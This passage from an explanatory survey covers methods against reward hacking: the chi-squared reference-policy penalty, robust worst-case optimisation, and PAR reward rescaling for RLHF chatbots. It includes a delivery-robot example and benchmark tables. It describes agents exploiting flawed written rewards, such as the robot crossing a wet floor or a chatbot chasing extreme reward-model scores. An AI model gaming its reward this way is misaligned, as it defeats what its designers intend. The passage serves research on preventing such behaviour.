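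It even reached 100% success when the researchers reversed the sign of the written reward. The network receives the written reward as an input, so it could learn that low values were good. A reward can therefore be badly wrong and still useful if it is wrong in a consistent way. The tomato reward is harder to repair because it makes the agent go to one place and stay there.

Five volunteers also gave 400 preferences for a window-opening task, and the method again learned faster than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the answers were not purely the volunteers' own judgements.

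### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the written reward alone and need no preferences. They argue that designers write rewards with some ordinary behaviour in mind, and that a reward goes wrong when the agent leaves that behaviour behind. In ordinary traffic, for example, high average speeds go with short commutes, but not when the agent's cars block a ramp. They assume that the written and intended rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent then maximises

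J_written(π) − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − ρ²).

Here J_written(π) is the average written reward per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the written reward under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how much the agent's visits differ from the reference policy's. If x(s, a) is the share of its time that each spends on action a in state s,

χ² = Σ x_agent(s, a)² / x_reference(s, a) − 1.

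The sum is large when the agent often does something that the reference policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the agent's penalised score exceeds the reference policy's, the agent also earns more intended reward than that policy.

Suppose the reference robot takes the shortcut on 10% of its trips, each delivery starts a new trip, and the intended wet-floor penalty is 10. The correlation is then 0.94 and λ is about 1.45.

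| Policy | Written reward per step | Penalty | Score | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 1.50 | 0.34 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| Reference policy | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Always the shortcut | 4.00 | 6.16 | −2.16 | −1.00 |

The penalty keeps the robot from always crossing the wet floor. But the reference policy scores higher than any other mixture of the two routes, including the designer's preferred policy, so the robot still crosses the wet floor on 10% of its trips.

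Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the same kinds of task as PBRR and on a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds at the penalty strength that worked best. The action-only penalty, which is common in chatbot training, compares the two policies' actions in each state but not which states they reach.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
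|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action-only penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented the worst failures in every task. Comparing actions alone did not help in the insulin task, where slightly smaller doses can eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

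In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty closed only about 11% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. PBRR came close to optimal with the same reference policy because it uses that policy only for comparison and does not have to stay near it. The χ² method therefore needs a reference policy that is already good, as well as an estimate of the correlation, but it does not need anyone to answer preference queries.

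*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* adds worst-case planning to this approach. In tests on the same kinds of task, the new method gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The paper also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' original program often underestimated how far the agent had strayed, because it undertrained the network that measures this. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the new method can list the weights in the worst-case reward, which could help a designer find the fault. There is still no principled way to choose the correlation.

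### Rescaling a nearly right reward

If a reward is wrong only at extreme values, it may be enough to make those values less attractive. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this for the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r of an answer with

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

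where r_ref is the score of an answer from the chatbot before this training. Raising an answer's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 increases the new reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0003. The chatbot therefore has little to gain from chasing extreme scores.

In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, and had another language model compare its answers with those from before the training. After adjustment for length, the trained model won 0.1% of the comparisons with the unmodified reward, 70.8% with PAR, and 67.0% with a simpler method that rescaled the reward using the lowest and highest scores seen so far.

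The formula would not help the delivery robot. With the corridor as the reference, the corridor's return of 6 becomes 0.50 and the shortcut's return of 8 becomes 0.88, so the robot still takes the shortcut. PAR never changes which of two outcomes has the higher reward, so it relies on the original reward ranking ordinary outcomes correctly. Fu and colleagues also found that PAR did little to improve the best version of a chatbot reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the chatbot good for longer, which makes it less important to stop training at the right time.
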